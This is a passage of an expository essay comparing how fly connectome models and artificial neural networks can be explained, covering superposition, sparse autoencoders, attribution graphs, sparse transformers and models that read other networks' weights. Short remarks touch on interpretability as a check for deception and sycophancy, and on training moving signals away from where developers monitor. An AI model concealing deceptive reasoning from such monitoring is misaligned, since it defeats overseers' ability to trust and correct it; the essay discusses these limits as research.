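Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how far a connectome narrows the possibilities in larger networks, and what else a modeller would need. They simulated pairs of networks. The "teacher" stood in for the brain, and the "student" had the same connections but different values for each neuron's gain (how steeply it responds to input) and bias (how active it is without input). They then trained the student's gains and biases to reproduce the teacher's activity.

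The connections alone were often not enough to make a student's neurons behave like the teacher's, even when the student performed the teacher's task. But when the training also included recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the student's other neurons came to match too. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent signals that the neurons share), not on the number of neurons.

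Suppose, as a simplified case, that a network has 1,000 neurons and the input to each is a mixture of only two signals, p and q, in proportions fixed by the wiring. Neuron 1 receives p + q, neuron 2 receives p − q, and neuron 3 receives 3p + q. If recordings at some moment show an input of 5 to neuron 1 and 1 to neuron 2, then p is 3 and q is 2, so the input to neuron 3 must be 11. The same two recordings determine the inputs to the other 997 neurons.

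The choice of neurons also matters. If neuron 4 receives 2p + 2q, recording it alongside neuron 1 adds nothing, because its input is always twice neuron 1's. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can identify the neurons whose recordings would help most. They tested it on the wiring of two fly circuits.

This is encouraging for anyone modelling a brain too large to record in full. However, the student used the same equations as the teacher, while someone modelling a real brain has to guess the equations too. Recordings that determine the activity may also not determine the mechanism. In the example, the signal p is a sum of many neurons' outputs, and different combinations of gains can produce the same p. Two such models would predict the same normal activity but might predict different effects of silencing a cell.

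### Fifty models of one visual system

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 flyvis models with the same wiring on the same task, so the models are a sample of the mechanisms that fit one connectome. According to *From Connectome to Computation*, a thesis on the project, the models still predicted different responses for the same neurons, which is why the team trained so many.

Some of the disagreements are about basic facts. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) describes two groups of flyvis models in which T4c, a type of motion-detecting cell, responds most strongly to opposite directions of motion. The groups' average task errors were 5.297 and 5.316, so performance gave almost no indication of which group was closer to the fly.

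Lappalainen and colleagues found that the models with the lowest task error also had the most realistic responses, and they based many of their predictions on the ten best. In *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026) tested whether low error reliably identifies realistic models by training new sets of flyvis models under nominally identical conditions. The new models performed about equally well, but the groups with the lowest error did not reliably match the responses that physiologists had measured in flies. Tiny differences in error could change how the groups ranked.

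The flyvis predictions that physiologists had already confirmed remain valid. Predictions for unrecorded cells are harder to trust, especially those about direction of motion. Predictions about whether a cell prefers light or dark are safer, because that preference depends mostly on the wiring.

The models also differ in how much they depend on particular cells. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, silenced the output of all the T4 and T5 cells, the fly's main motion detectors, in each of the 50 models. Forty models then reproduced their normal response to at most two of eight test clips, but two models still did so for six. The comparison is imperfect because the small network that reads out each model's answer takes some of its input directly from T4 and T5. Even so, a lesion study of one flyvis model could reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for another.

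A harder task does not necessarily remove this freedom. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 artificial networks on four tasks of the kind neuroscientists use (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*). More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights more different.

### Three ways to compare real and random wiring

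Modellers often argue that a circuit's wiring matters by showing that it outperforms a null wiring. But both versions also need physiological values, and the winner can depend on how the modeller chooses them. Liu distinguishes three procedures:

1. **Shared tuning.** Find values that make the model with the real wiring work, then use the same values with the null wiring.
2. **Separate tuning.** Find the best values for each wiring on its own.
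3. **Constrained tuning.** Tune each wiring separately, but only within limits set by independent measurements of the animal.

Shared tuning is the usual practice. Shiu and colleagues used it in their null-wiring test, and so did Minnick and colleagues. It favours the real wiring even if the two wirings are equally good, as a made-up example with four physiological settings shows:

| Setting | Score with real wiring | Score with null wiring |
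|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The real and null wirings both average 0.725 across all settings. If a modeller keeps only the settings where the real wiring scores at least 0.8, A and C remain, and there the real wiring averages 0.9 and the null 0.75. This apparent advantage of 0.15 arises only because the modeller has discarded the setting that suited the null. If the modeller tunes each wiring separately, both have a best score of 0.9. If measurements show that the animal can only be in setting B or D, the null scores 0.3 higher.

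Liu derives a formula for the size of this bias when the two wirings are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve:

bias = σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

Here σ is the spread of the scores across settings, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. The factor λ is 0.80 if half of the settings pass the test and 1.75 if only a tenth do. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the bias is 0.04 if half pass and almost 0.09 if a tenth do. A modeller who keeps only the few settings that make the real wiring work therefore gives it a larger false advantage.

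To measure the bias directly, Liu took several shuffled versions of a circuit, labelled one of them "real" and compared it with the others under shared tuning. The falsely labelled wiring did better on average for all six kinds of shuffle, by 0.015 to 0.184.

### Claims that survive and one that reverses

Liu then applied the procedures to models of fly circuits, trying hundreds of physiological settings for two of them. Two claims about wiring held up, and one did not:

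| Claim | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Constrained tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment improve learning | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| The head-direction wiring is needed to remember a heading | +0.72 | about +0.6 | No suitable measurements |
| The outputs of the mushroom body's main cells improve learning | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

Each number is the score of the real wiring minus that of a null wiring. In the mushroom-body tests, the model learned whether each of 60 odours was good or bad, and its score was the fraction it still got right at the end. Dopamine neurons that signal reward and those that signal punishment mostly reach different output cells, and mixing up their targets made the model forget more. The null wiring did not score clearly higher than the real wiring in any of the 200 settings.

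The head-direction circuit represents the direction a fly is facing with a bump of activity on a ring of neurons. In Liu's model, the real wiring maintained this bump in darkness in 42% of 400 settings. Wirings with every connection reshuffled failed in all of the tested settings, which is strong evidence that the model's success depends on how the neurons are connected.

The claim that reversed concerns Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main cells, which come in three subtypes with different outputs. Liu made the null wiring by shuffling outputs among Kenyon cells, ignoring subtype. Which wiring did better then depended almost entirely on the proportion of active Kenyon cells that belonged to the α′β′ subtype, which had not been measured. The real wiring did better when this proportion was below about 15%, and the shuffled wiring did better when it was above about 22%.

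The α′β′ cells make up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. Experiments have found them to be the most excitable subtype, so they should make up a larger fraction of the active cells, and Liu's constrained tuning allowed only settings where they did. Shared tuning kept mostly settings where that fraction was low, because it kept only those where the real-wiring model learned well, and the model learned worse as the fraction rose.

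Published imaging gives a more exact value for the α′β′ share of active cells. An odour activates about 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10% of the 1,771 αβ cells and 7% of the 2,489 γ cells. That makes about 275, 177 and 174 active cells, so the α′β′ share is 275 out of 626, or 44%. Liu ran the model again with shares of 34 to 50%. With the real wiring, the model learned adequately in only 1 of 120 settings, and its average score was 0.51, barely better than guessing. With the shuffled wiring, it learned in about a third of the settings.

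Real flies learn about odours with this wiring, so the result does not show that the wiring is worse than random. More likely, the model lacks something the fly has, such as inhibition that acts differently on each subtype. The task may also differ too much from the imaging conditions. Shared tuning would have hidden the problem by selecting α′β′ shares that the imaging rules out.

### Unfair starting points

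Training can introduce the same bias. Liu showed this with a version of the flyvis connectome in which every connection points the opposite way across the eye's grid, as if the circuit had been turned 180 degrees. A model with this reversed wiring can do the task almost as well as the original, with an error within about 0.07 of the original's 5.25.

But when the mirrored model used the original's physiological values and readout, its error was 7.01, higher than the 5.77 of a model that detects no motion at all. A wiring with its spatial pattern scrambled had an error of 5.74. With shared tuning, a nearly equivalent wiring therefore performed worse than a damaged one in all 50 flyvis models. The order stayed the same in the five models that Liu retrained for 20,000 steps.

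Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that an apparent advantage of the fly's wiring over random wiring disappeared when both networks started training from the same random values. When both started with values from a model trained on the real wiring, the real network had the lower error after five training steps, 0.514 against 0.698. With the same random starting values, the random network's error minus the real network's fell from 0.184 to −0.002. The real network had also seemed to need less activity, but this difference disappeared when Dhiman compared it with a randomized network that kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections.

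This shows that the original comparison was unfair, but it doesn't show that the wiring is useless. Dhiman trained the networks for only 5 or 10 steps, while the published flyvis models took about 250,000, and two networks that start out equally bad may end up very different after longer training.

A longer experiment did find an advantage for the fly's real wiring. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, took the wiring of the male fly's nervous system and trained the strength of each of its 25.6 million connections from random starting values. One version learned to add numbers with sums up to 100. On sums it had not seen, it was right 92.8% of the time on average, compared with 67.9% for rewired networks. Another version learned to match simulated touches on the fly's legs with English descriptions of their order. It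 scored 61.6%, compared with 44.2% for rewired networks and about 17% for guessing.

Each network in this experiment was trained separately, so the comparison is closer to separate tuning. The cause of the advantage is still unclear. In the fly's wiring, about 30% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired networks. Two-way connections may help any network retain information. If so, a random network with enough of them might do as well as the fly's.

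Choosing a null wiring is difficult because rewiring changes many things at once. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes random versions of a fly connectome with different limits on the total length of wiring. With the loosest limits, nearly every neuron became active by the second step of the simulation. Such a network could fail at a visual task just because too many neurons are active, and we would learn little from that failure about the finer pattern of the real connections.

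Cho and colleagues' networks also show that a wiring map alone determines little about what a network does. The same wiring supported addition with one set of connection strengths and descriptions of touch with another, and the fly presumably uses it for neither task.

### Many explanations of a fully known network

In all these cases, the modellers lacked measurements. Researchers can measure everything inside an artificial network, but they can still explain the same network in incompatible ways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

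There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either check succeeds. Both methods always give the same answer but use different steps, so it is reasonable to ask which method a particular network uses.

Méloux and colleagues used two common strategies to find out. In one, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical step. A network with two hidden layers of three units contained 85 perfect circuits, and each had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

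The number is large partly because the same activations can support different readings. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. An interpreter who counts any activation above 0.5 as "yes" will say that the unit computes OR, while one who draws the line at 1.5 will say AND. Each reading starts a different explanation, and Méloux and colleagues kept the explanations whose later steps remained consistent.

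In the other strategy, they began with a candidate method and looked for places in the network that might carry out its steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input while inserting activations saved from another, then checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. They tried just two methods and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit strategy rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

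These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a large one. Large networks have to do many things with the same parts, which may leave less room for rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it does.

The underdetermination in the XOR network also differs from that in brains. Competing models of the fly disagree about physical facts, because nobody knows the true excitabilities and synaptic strengths. In the XOR network, every weight and activation is known, so the competing explanations are only different ways to describe the same mechanism more briefly. The usual tests are too weak to choose between them.

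### When the freedom is harmless

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that we should judge explanations by whether they help us predict and control a system. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a moving object in different terms but predict the same motion. If two explanations of a network predict the same result for every possible intervention, choosing between them makes no practical difference.

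The same can be true in a brain. Liu checked 52 pairs, each consisting of a claim about wiring and an unmeasured physiological quantity. Measuring the quantity could reverse the claim in only two pairs, both of which involved the α′β′ share. Physiologists may therefore be able to settle a particular question while leaving many quantities unmeasured.

But the reply requires the explanations to agree about every intervention that matters, a stronger condition than passing the tests in Méloux's study. That study tested each candidate method by intervening only on the steps that method proposed, so two candidates could both score perfectly without undergoing the same test. For the unit with activations of 0, 1 and 2, the OR reading implies that raising the activation from 1 to 2 should not affect later steps, while the AND reading implies that it should. Anyone with the network's file can make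 that change and check the result. If that change and lowering the activation from 1 to 0 both affect the output, neither reading is complete, and it would be more accurate to say that the unit counts its inputs.

In a brain, the same kind of test may require a new experiment on a living animal. Whether it is worth doing depends on what the model will be used for. For the two neurons at the start, a model with the wrong excitability would still correctly predict how B responds to A, but its prediction for a treatment that stimulates B directly would be wrong by a factor of four.

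## What a complete map of an artificial network does and does not reveal

Interpretability researchers can read every parameter and activation of a network. They can also copy the network exactly, change one number in the copy and run both versions on the same text as often as they like. Sharkey and colleagues point out that nobody can have this much access to a biological system or control over it.

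Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr to describe what is still missing. To understand a system that processes information, Marr wanted to know what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry it out. Engineers understand a language model's hardware, wrote the code for its multiplications and chose its training objective, but they still can't predict many of its abilities from the objective, the training data and the architecture. The model runs the same sequence of multiplications whether it translates a poem or adds two numbers, so the difference in procedure must come from the values of its parameters and activations.

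Working out what each unit responds to sometimes reveals the procedure in networks that process images, where some units respond only to curves, for example. In language models, units that respond to only one kind of thing seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

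### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two units but the network needs to keep track of three features: whether a text contains French, computer code or a recipe. Two directions on a plane can be at right angles, but three can't. The best the network can do is to space them 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- Code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Recipe: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their directions add up. A unit in the next layer can read a feature by using that feature's direction as its weights. As before, a negative result becomes zero.

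| Features present | Activations | French reading | Code reading | Recipe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 → 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readings are exact, because the function that removes negative numbers also removes the false readings of −0.5. When more than one is present, the readings contain errors called interference. Two features each appear at half their true strength. With all three, the directions cancel, so the network represents the text in the same way as text with none of the features.

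Interference does little harm if features rarely occur together. Suppose a network has three features to store, each present in a text independently of the others. If each is present in 5% of texts, two or more will coincide in only 0.7%, and the network does better to store all three and accept an occasional error. If each is present in half of all texts, two or more will coincide in half of them, and the network may do better to store two properly and ignore the third.

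Elhage and colleagues observed this choice in small networks that they trained to squeeze a list of features x through a few units and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, each column of W is one feature's direction, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. With five features and two units, the result depended on how often the features were present. When they were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a strength of 1 produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for each neighbour. If training sets the bias b to −0.31, the false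 readings disappear, but the correct reading falls to 0.69.

Real networks have room for many more features, because although a layer of n units has only n perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that a trained network may be a noisy, compressed version of a much larger one with a separate unit for every feature. They demonstrated superposition only in toy networks and said it was very unclear how far the results generalise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, adds that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

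Neuroscientists have also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues recount that early interpretability researchers borrowed the idea that the single neuron is the basic working part from neuroscience, and that it failed in much the same way. But mixed responses alone don't show that brains use superposition. If a network stores two features in two units, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both units respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. To demonstrate superposition, researchers have to show that there are more features than units, which is difficult in a brain because recordings usually cover only a small share of the neurons.

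In some layers of an artificial network, individual units have no special role. Elhage and colleagues give the example of the layer that turns words into lists of numbers. An engineer could rotate all of these lists and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, which would change many of the parameters but none of the outputs. Two complete maps can therefore look very different even though the networks they describe behave identically.

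### Sparse autoencoders

If a network has packed many features into a few units, a second network might be able to unpack them. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces the main tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, back to the superposition hypothesis. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and save the activations of one layer. Each saved list of activations is x.
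2. The encoder turns x into a longer list, f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e). Each entry in f is the strength of one candidate feature.
3. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list, x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the loss, ||x − x̂||² + λ||f||₁.

The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, which is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to represent each x with few features.

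The three directions from the earlier example show why the penalty is necessary. The activations (1, 0) could represent French at strength 1, or French at 1.5 with code and recipe at 0.5 each, because the extra amounts cancel. Both descriptions rebuild (1, 0) exactly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second. With λ = 0.1, their losses are 0.1 and 0.25, so training favours the first.

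After training, researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) recall in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their company, Anthropic, used an autoencoder on a single-layer language model in 2023 and found features for Hebrew script and for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. Researchers can then use these features in place of polysemantic units.

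The penalty also introduces errors. In the example, lowering the French strength from 1 to 0.95 raises the reconstruction error by 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the autoencoder learns to understate the feature. More generally, x̂ never quite equals x, and the difference may contain something the network uses. The researchers also choose λ and the length of f, and different choices can give different features. One autoencoder might find a single feature for Texas, while a larger one splits it into features such as Texan law and Texan cities.

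An autoencoder also describes only what is present in one layer, not how the network computed those features or what later layers do with them. Researchers can calculate the weights between features, but superposition affects these too. Suppose a layer only has to pass on French, code and recipe unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. With directions 120 degrees apart, the weights to the others are −0.5. This is a by-product of storing three features in two units, but someone reading the wiring diagram would conclude that French text suppresses code.

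Olah and colleagues call these by-products interference weights. They trained pairs of toy networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting values. The weights that served the task were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy network, the two kinds overlapped in size, so researchers could not remove the interference by discarding small weights. Researchers could instead delete each weight in turn to see whether performance suffers, but a model with 30 million features has about 900 trillion pairs of features to test. Olah and colleagues suggest, in a note they describe as preliminary, that interference weights may be the fundamental obstacle to explaining how a whole model works.

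### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph avoids much of this problem by explaining only one response to one prompt. Features that are inactive on that prompt have no effect, so researchers can ignore their weights. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

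They began with a replacement model, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail. The replacement model substitutes 30 million features for the original model's units and learns to predict what those units will output, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. For each prompt, the team copied the attention values from the original model and added error nodes to account for the difference between the two models. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, removed the parts that made little difference, and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

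One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly completed it with "Austin". The graph contained two paths to this answer, and the model used both at once. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The second went directly from Dallas to Austin, a memorised association.

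The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for capitals, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This last result is strong evidence for the Texas step, because the graph predicted a specific new answer as well as the loss of the old one. The way the team made the changes guaranteed some of the effects on other features, so they put most weight on the model's answers.

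The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples from that quarter and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the graph takes the attention values as given, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The set of features can also be incomplete. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the planned rhyme that were active before the line began in about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word.

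This uncertainty matters if developers want to check a model for deception. Finding a deceptive step would be informative, but Lindsey and colleagues say that finding none should be only slightly reassuring, because there is a good chance the method missed one.

### Networks with most weights at zero

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to interpret from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had just a few connections and the network was less able to spread a feature over many units.

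The team then chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They removed a unit by fixing its activation at its average value. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models. A model still did a task just as well when the team removed everything outside the task's circuit, but did far worse when they removed the circuit itself.

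In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention operation uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit has nine connections. Its components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could check all of them. Interpreting a circuit like this took roughly one day of a researcher's time.

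A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding symbols, and the model writes two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. This mechanism implies that the model should make mistakes on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among ten symbols has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the same list has 40 symbols, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly write one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists cause this error. Long lists also caused it in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that dense models use a related method.

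*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. In a dense model, one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so it has no single role to describe.

The drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes predictions worse. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build a leading commercial model this way.

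Gao and colleagues have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test had a weaker effect. If this approach works on larger models, developers could use it to study one important behaviour, such as deception, without explaining everything else. Gao and colleagues also concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which is what Lillicrap and Kording expect of brains.

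### Reading weights with another AI

In November 2026, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a language model can interpret and change another network's weights directly (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network and asked which video game the network had learned to play. Without any tools, Astra correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence.

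This was easier than it sounds. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the network's inputs corresponded to squares of the game's grid and had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". With three lines of code, he mapped the squares to which the first layer gave the most weight. In the Breakout map, the player appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, like the game's paddle.

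Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, without training it. Astra, which was allowed to run Qwen on practice problems, changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) explains that Qwen had often got stuck repeating itself. The edit reduced the share of answers that hit the length limit from 93% to 33%, so it removed an obstacle rather than teaching the model any mathematics. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, an established technique for pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction. Astra therefore needed to find a direction associated with repetition, but did not need to understand how Qwen solves equations.

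Astra failed at a task closer to what safety researchers need, which was to tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). It gave no correct answer in four attempts. When it could also look at attention values on texts of its choice, it was right in all three attempts, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

A much larger test followed later that month. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, repairing or analysing small networks. It could write programs to examine the weights and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything. It solved 83% of the problems, and its success depended on what determined the right answer:

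| What determines the right answer | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 94% |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra did not have | 514 of 742 | 69% |

In the first group, Astra might have to answer a purely mathematical question, such as the largest output a network can produce. In the last, it might have to repair a network that recognises pet breeds so that it works on photographs Astra has never seen. Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained networks. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed, Astra had relied on false, unchecked assumptions, for instance that two networks with similar weights would behave alike.

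The 83% excludes 149 failures on problems that nobody had shown to be solvable under the rules, and counting them would lower the figure to 76%. But the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks, so these failures may not last long.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether a model that names a network's task has worked it out from the weights. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the weights of small image classifiers, without tools or labels. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of pictures in ten categories, which people nearly always list in the same order. Claude recognised the dataset and noticed that the output weights fell into two groups, vehicles and animals.

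Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the categories as though they were in the usual order and got all nine of the pairs it interpreted wrong. It read the car and truck outputs as deer and horse, for example. When given a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, Claude described animal photographs and labelled the output for trees "frog". Its arithmetic on the weights was mostly accurate, but it supplied the categories' meanings from memory. Most of these tests were run only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be beyond any reader.

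*Weight Oracles* (2026) reports better results from a language model trained specifically to read weights. The model predicted the outputs of toy networks with 99% accuracy, but only when the calculation was divided into explicit steps. It had all the weights from the start, so the difficulty was in combining the steps. Predicting outputs in this way also simulates the network but does not yet explain it.

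Ahmed's renumbering test suggests that the weights alone cannot reveal that output 4 means "tree". That meaning depends on the pictures and labels used in training, or on how the network responds to a tree. Brain maps have the same limitation. Shiu and colleagues could predict how a fly feeds because earlier experiments had identified the neurons that detect sugar. Without that knowledge, their model would still have produced spikes, but they could not have identified any of them as a response to food.

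### Is a brain or an artificial network easier to understand?

Artificial networks may be easier to understand than brains because researchers have exact access to them and their parts are simple. Every unit in a layer follows the same short formula and sends signals only through recorded connections. Pyramidal neurons, by contrast, do far more than add up their inputs, and neuropeptides can carry signals between neurons that aren't wired together. Researchers can test an idea about how an artificial network works on millions of inputs in an afternoon. Every copy of a released model has the same parameters, so what they learn from one copy applies to all of them.

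The brain's large-scale organisation is much the same from person to person. The visual cortex is at the back of the head in everyone. The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain that is important for movement, has much the same position and function in different people and even in different species. Brains are this consistent because genes guide most of the long-range wiring before birth. An adult neuron can alter its connections within a small neighbourhood, but it can't move the far end of its axon to another part of the brain. When a stroke destroys a piece of cortex, much of the recovery comes from surviving tissue close to the damage. Neurologists can therefore apply what they learned from one patient to the next.

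Training gives artificial networks no such fixed plan. Training starts from random values, so a function can end up in different units each time, spread across several layers or appear in more than one place. Researchers who have explained one model may have to start again with its successor. Brains could also be easier to monitor because their rewiring is limited. A person whose fear shows up in a particular region probably can't learn to feel the same fear in another, but further training might move a signal in an artificial network away from where developers are looking for it.

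Both arguments need qualifying. Artificial networks do have some organisation. Image models trained separately often develop similar curve detectors, and Lindsey and colleagues found that paths through a language model typically start with features for particular words, pass through more abstract ones and end with features that promote particular outputs. In the brain, fixed wiring limits where a function can be but is weaker evidence of how the function works. An artificial network's wiring is usually fixed too, and Cho and colleagues trained the same fly wiring to do two unrelated tasks by changing only the connection strengths.

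It is therefore easier to learn which part does what in a brain than in an artificial network, but harder to learn how a part does it. Researchers needed decades to work out how the fly detects motion, but only about a day to interpret the quotation-mark circuit once they had isolated it. This comparison favours artificial networks, because Gao and colleagues designed theirs to be readable and chose a very simple task. Nobody has a similarly complete account of a large commercial model, and Méloux and colleagues showed that even a tiny network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests.

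Engineers might combine the two advantages by building networks from specialised modules with fixed, narrow connections between them. Developers would then know where to look for a function and could still measure everything inside it. Results from the sparse models suggest that restricting connections makes circuits easier to follow, but companies would have little reason to use a modular network unless it needed far less than 100 times the computation of an ordinary one.

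## Randomness in brains and in artificial networks

Even if researchers measured every physiological quantity in a brain, including each neuron's excitability and each synapse's strength, they could not predict exactly when each neuron would fire, because synapses release their transmitter partly at random. This randomness does not rule out modelling a brain, since a program can also draw random numbers, but even a good model should not be expected to predict exact firing times. In an artificial network, chance usually enters only after the network has finished its calculation, and engineers can switch it off.

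### Random release at a synapse

Neurons store transmitter in small packets called vesicles. When a spike reaches a synapse, each of the sites that could release a vesicle may or may not do so. *Identifiability of a Binomial Synapse* traces the standard description of this process to Del Castillo and Katz, who noticed that the responses of a receiving cell came in multiples of a small unit. In the resulting binomial model, a connection has n release sites, each site releases a vesicle with probability p, and each vesicle adds an amount q to the response. The sites act independently of one another. Over many spikes, the response then has

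mean = npq

variance = np(1 − p)q²

Suppose a connection has n = 5 sites, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2 mV. The mean response is 0.3 mV and the variance is 0.042 mV², which gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 mV. The chance that all five sites fail is (1 − 0.3)^5 ≈ 0.17, so about 17% of spikes have no effect.

| Vesicles released | Response | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 mV | 16.8% |
| 1 | 0.2 mV | 36.0% |
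| 2 | 0.4 mV | 30.9% |
| 3 | 0.6 mV | 13.2% |
| 4 | 0.8 mV | 2.8% |
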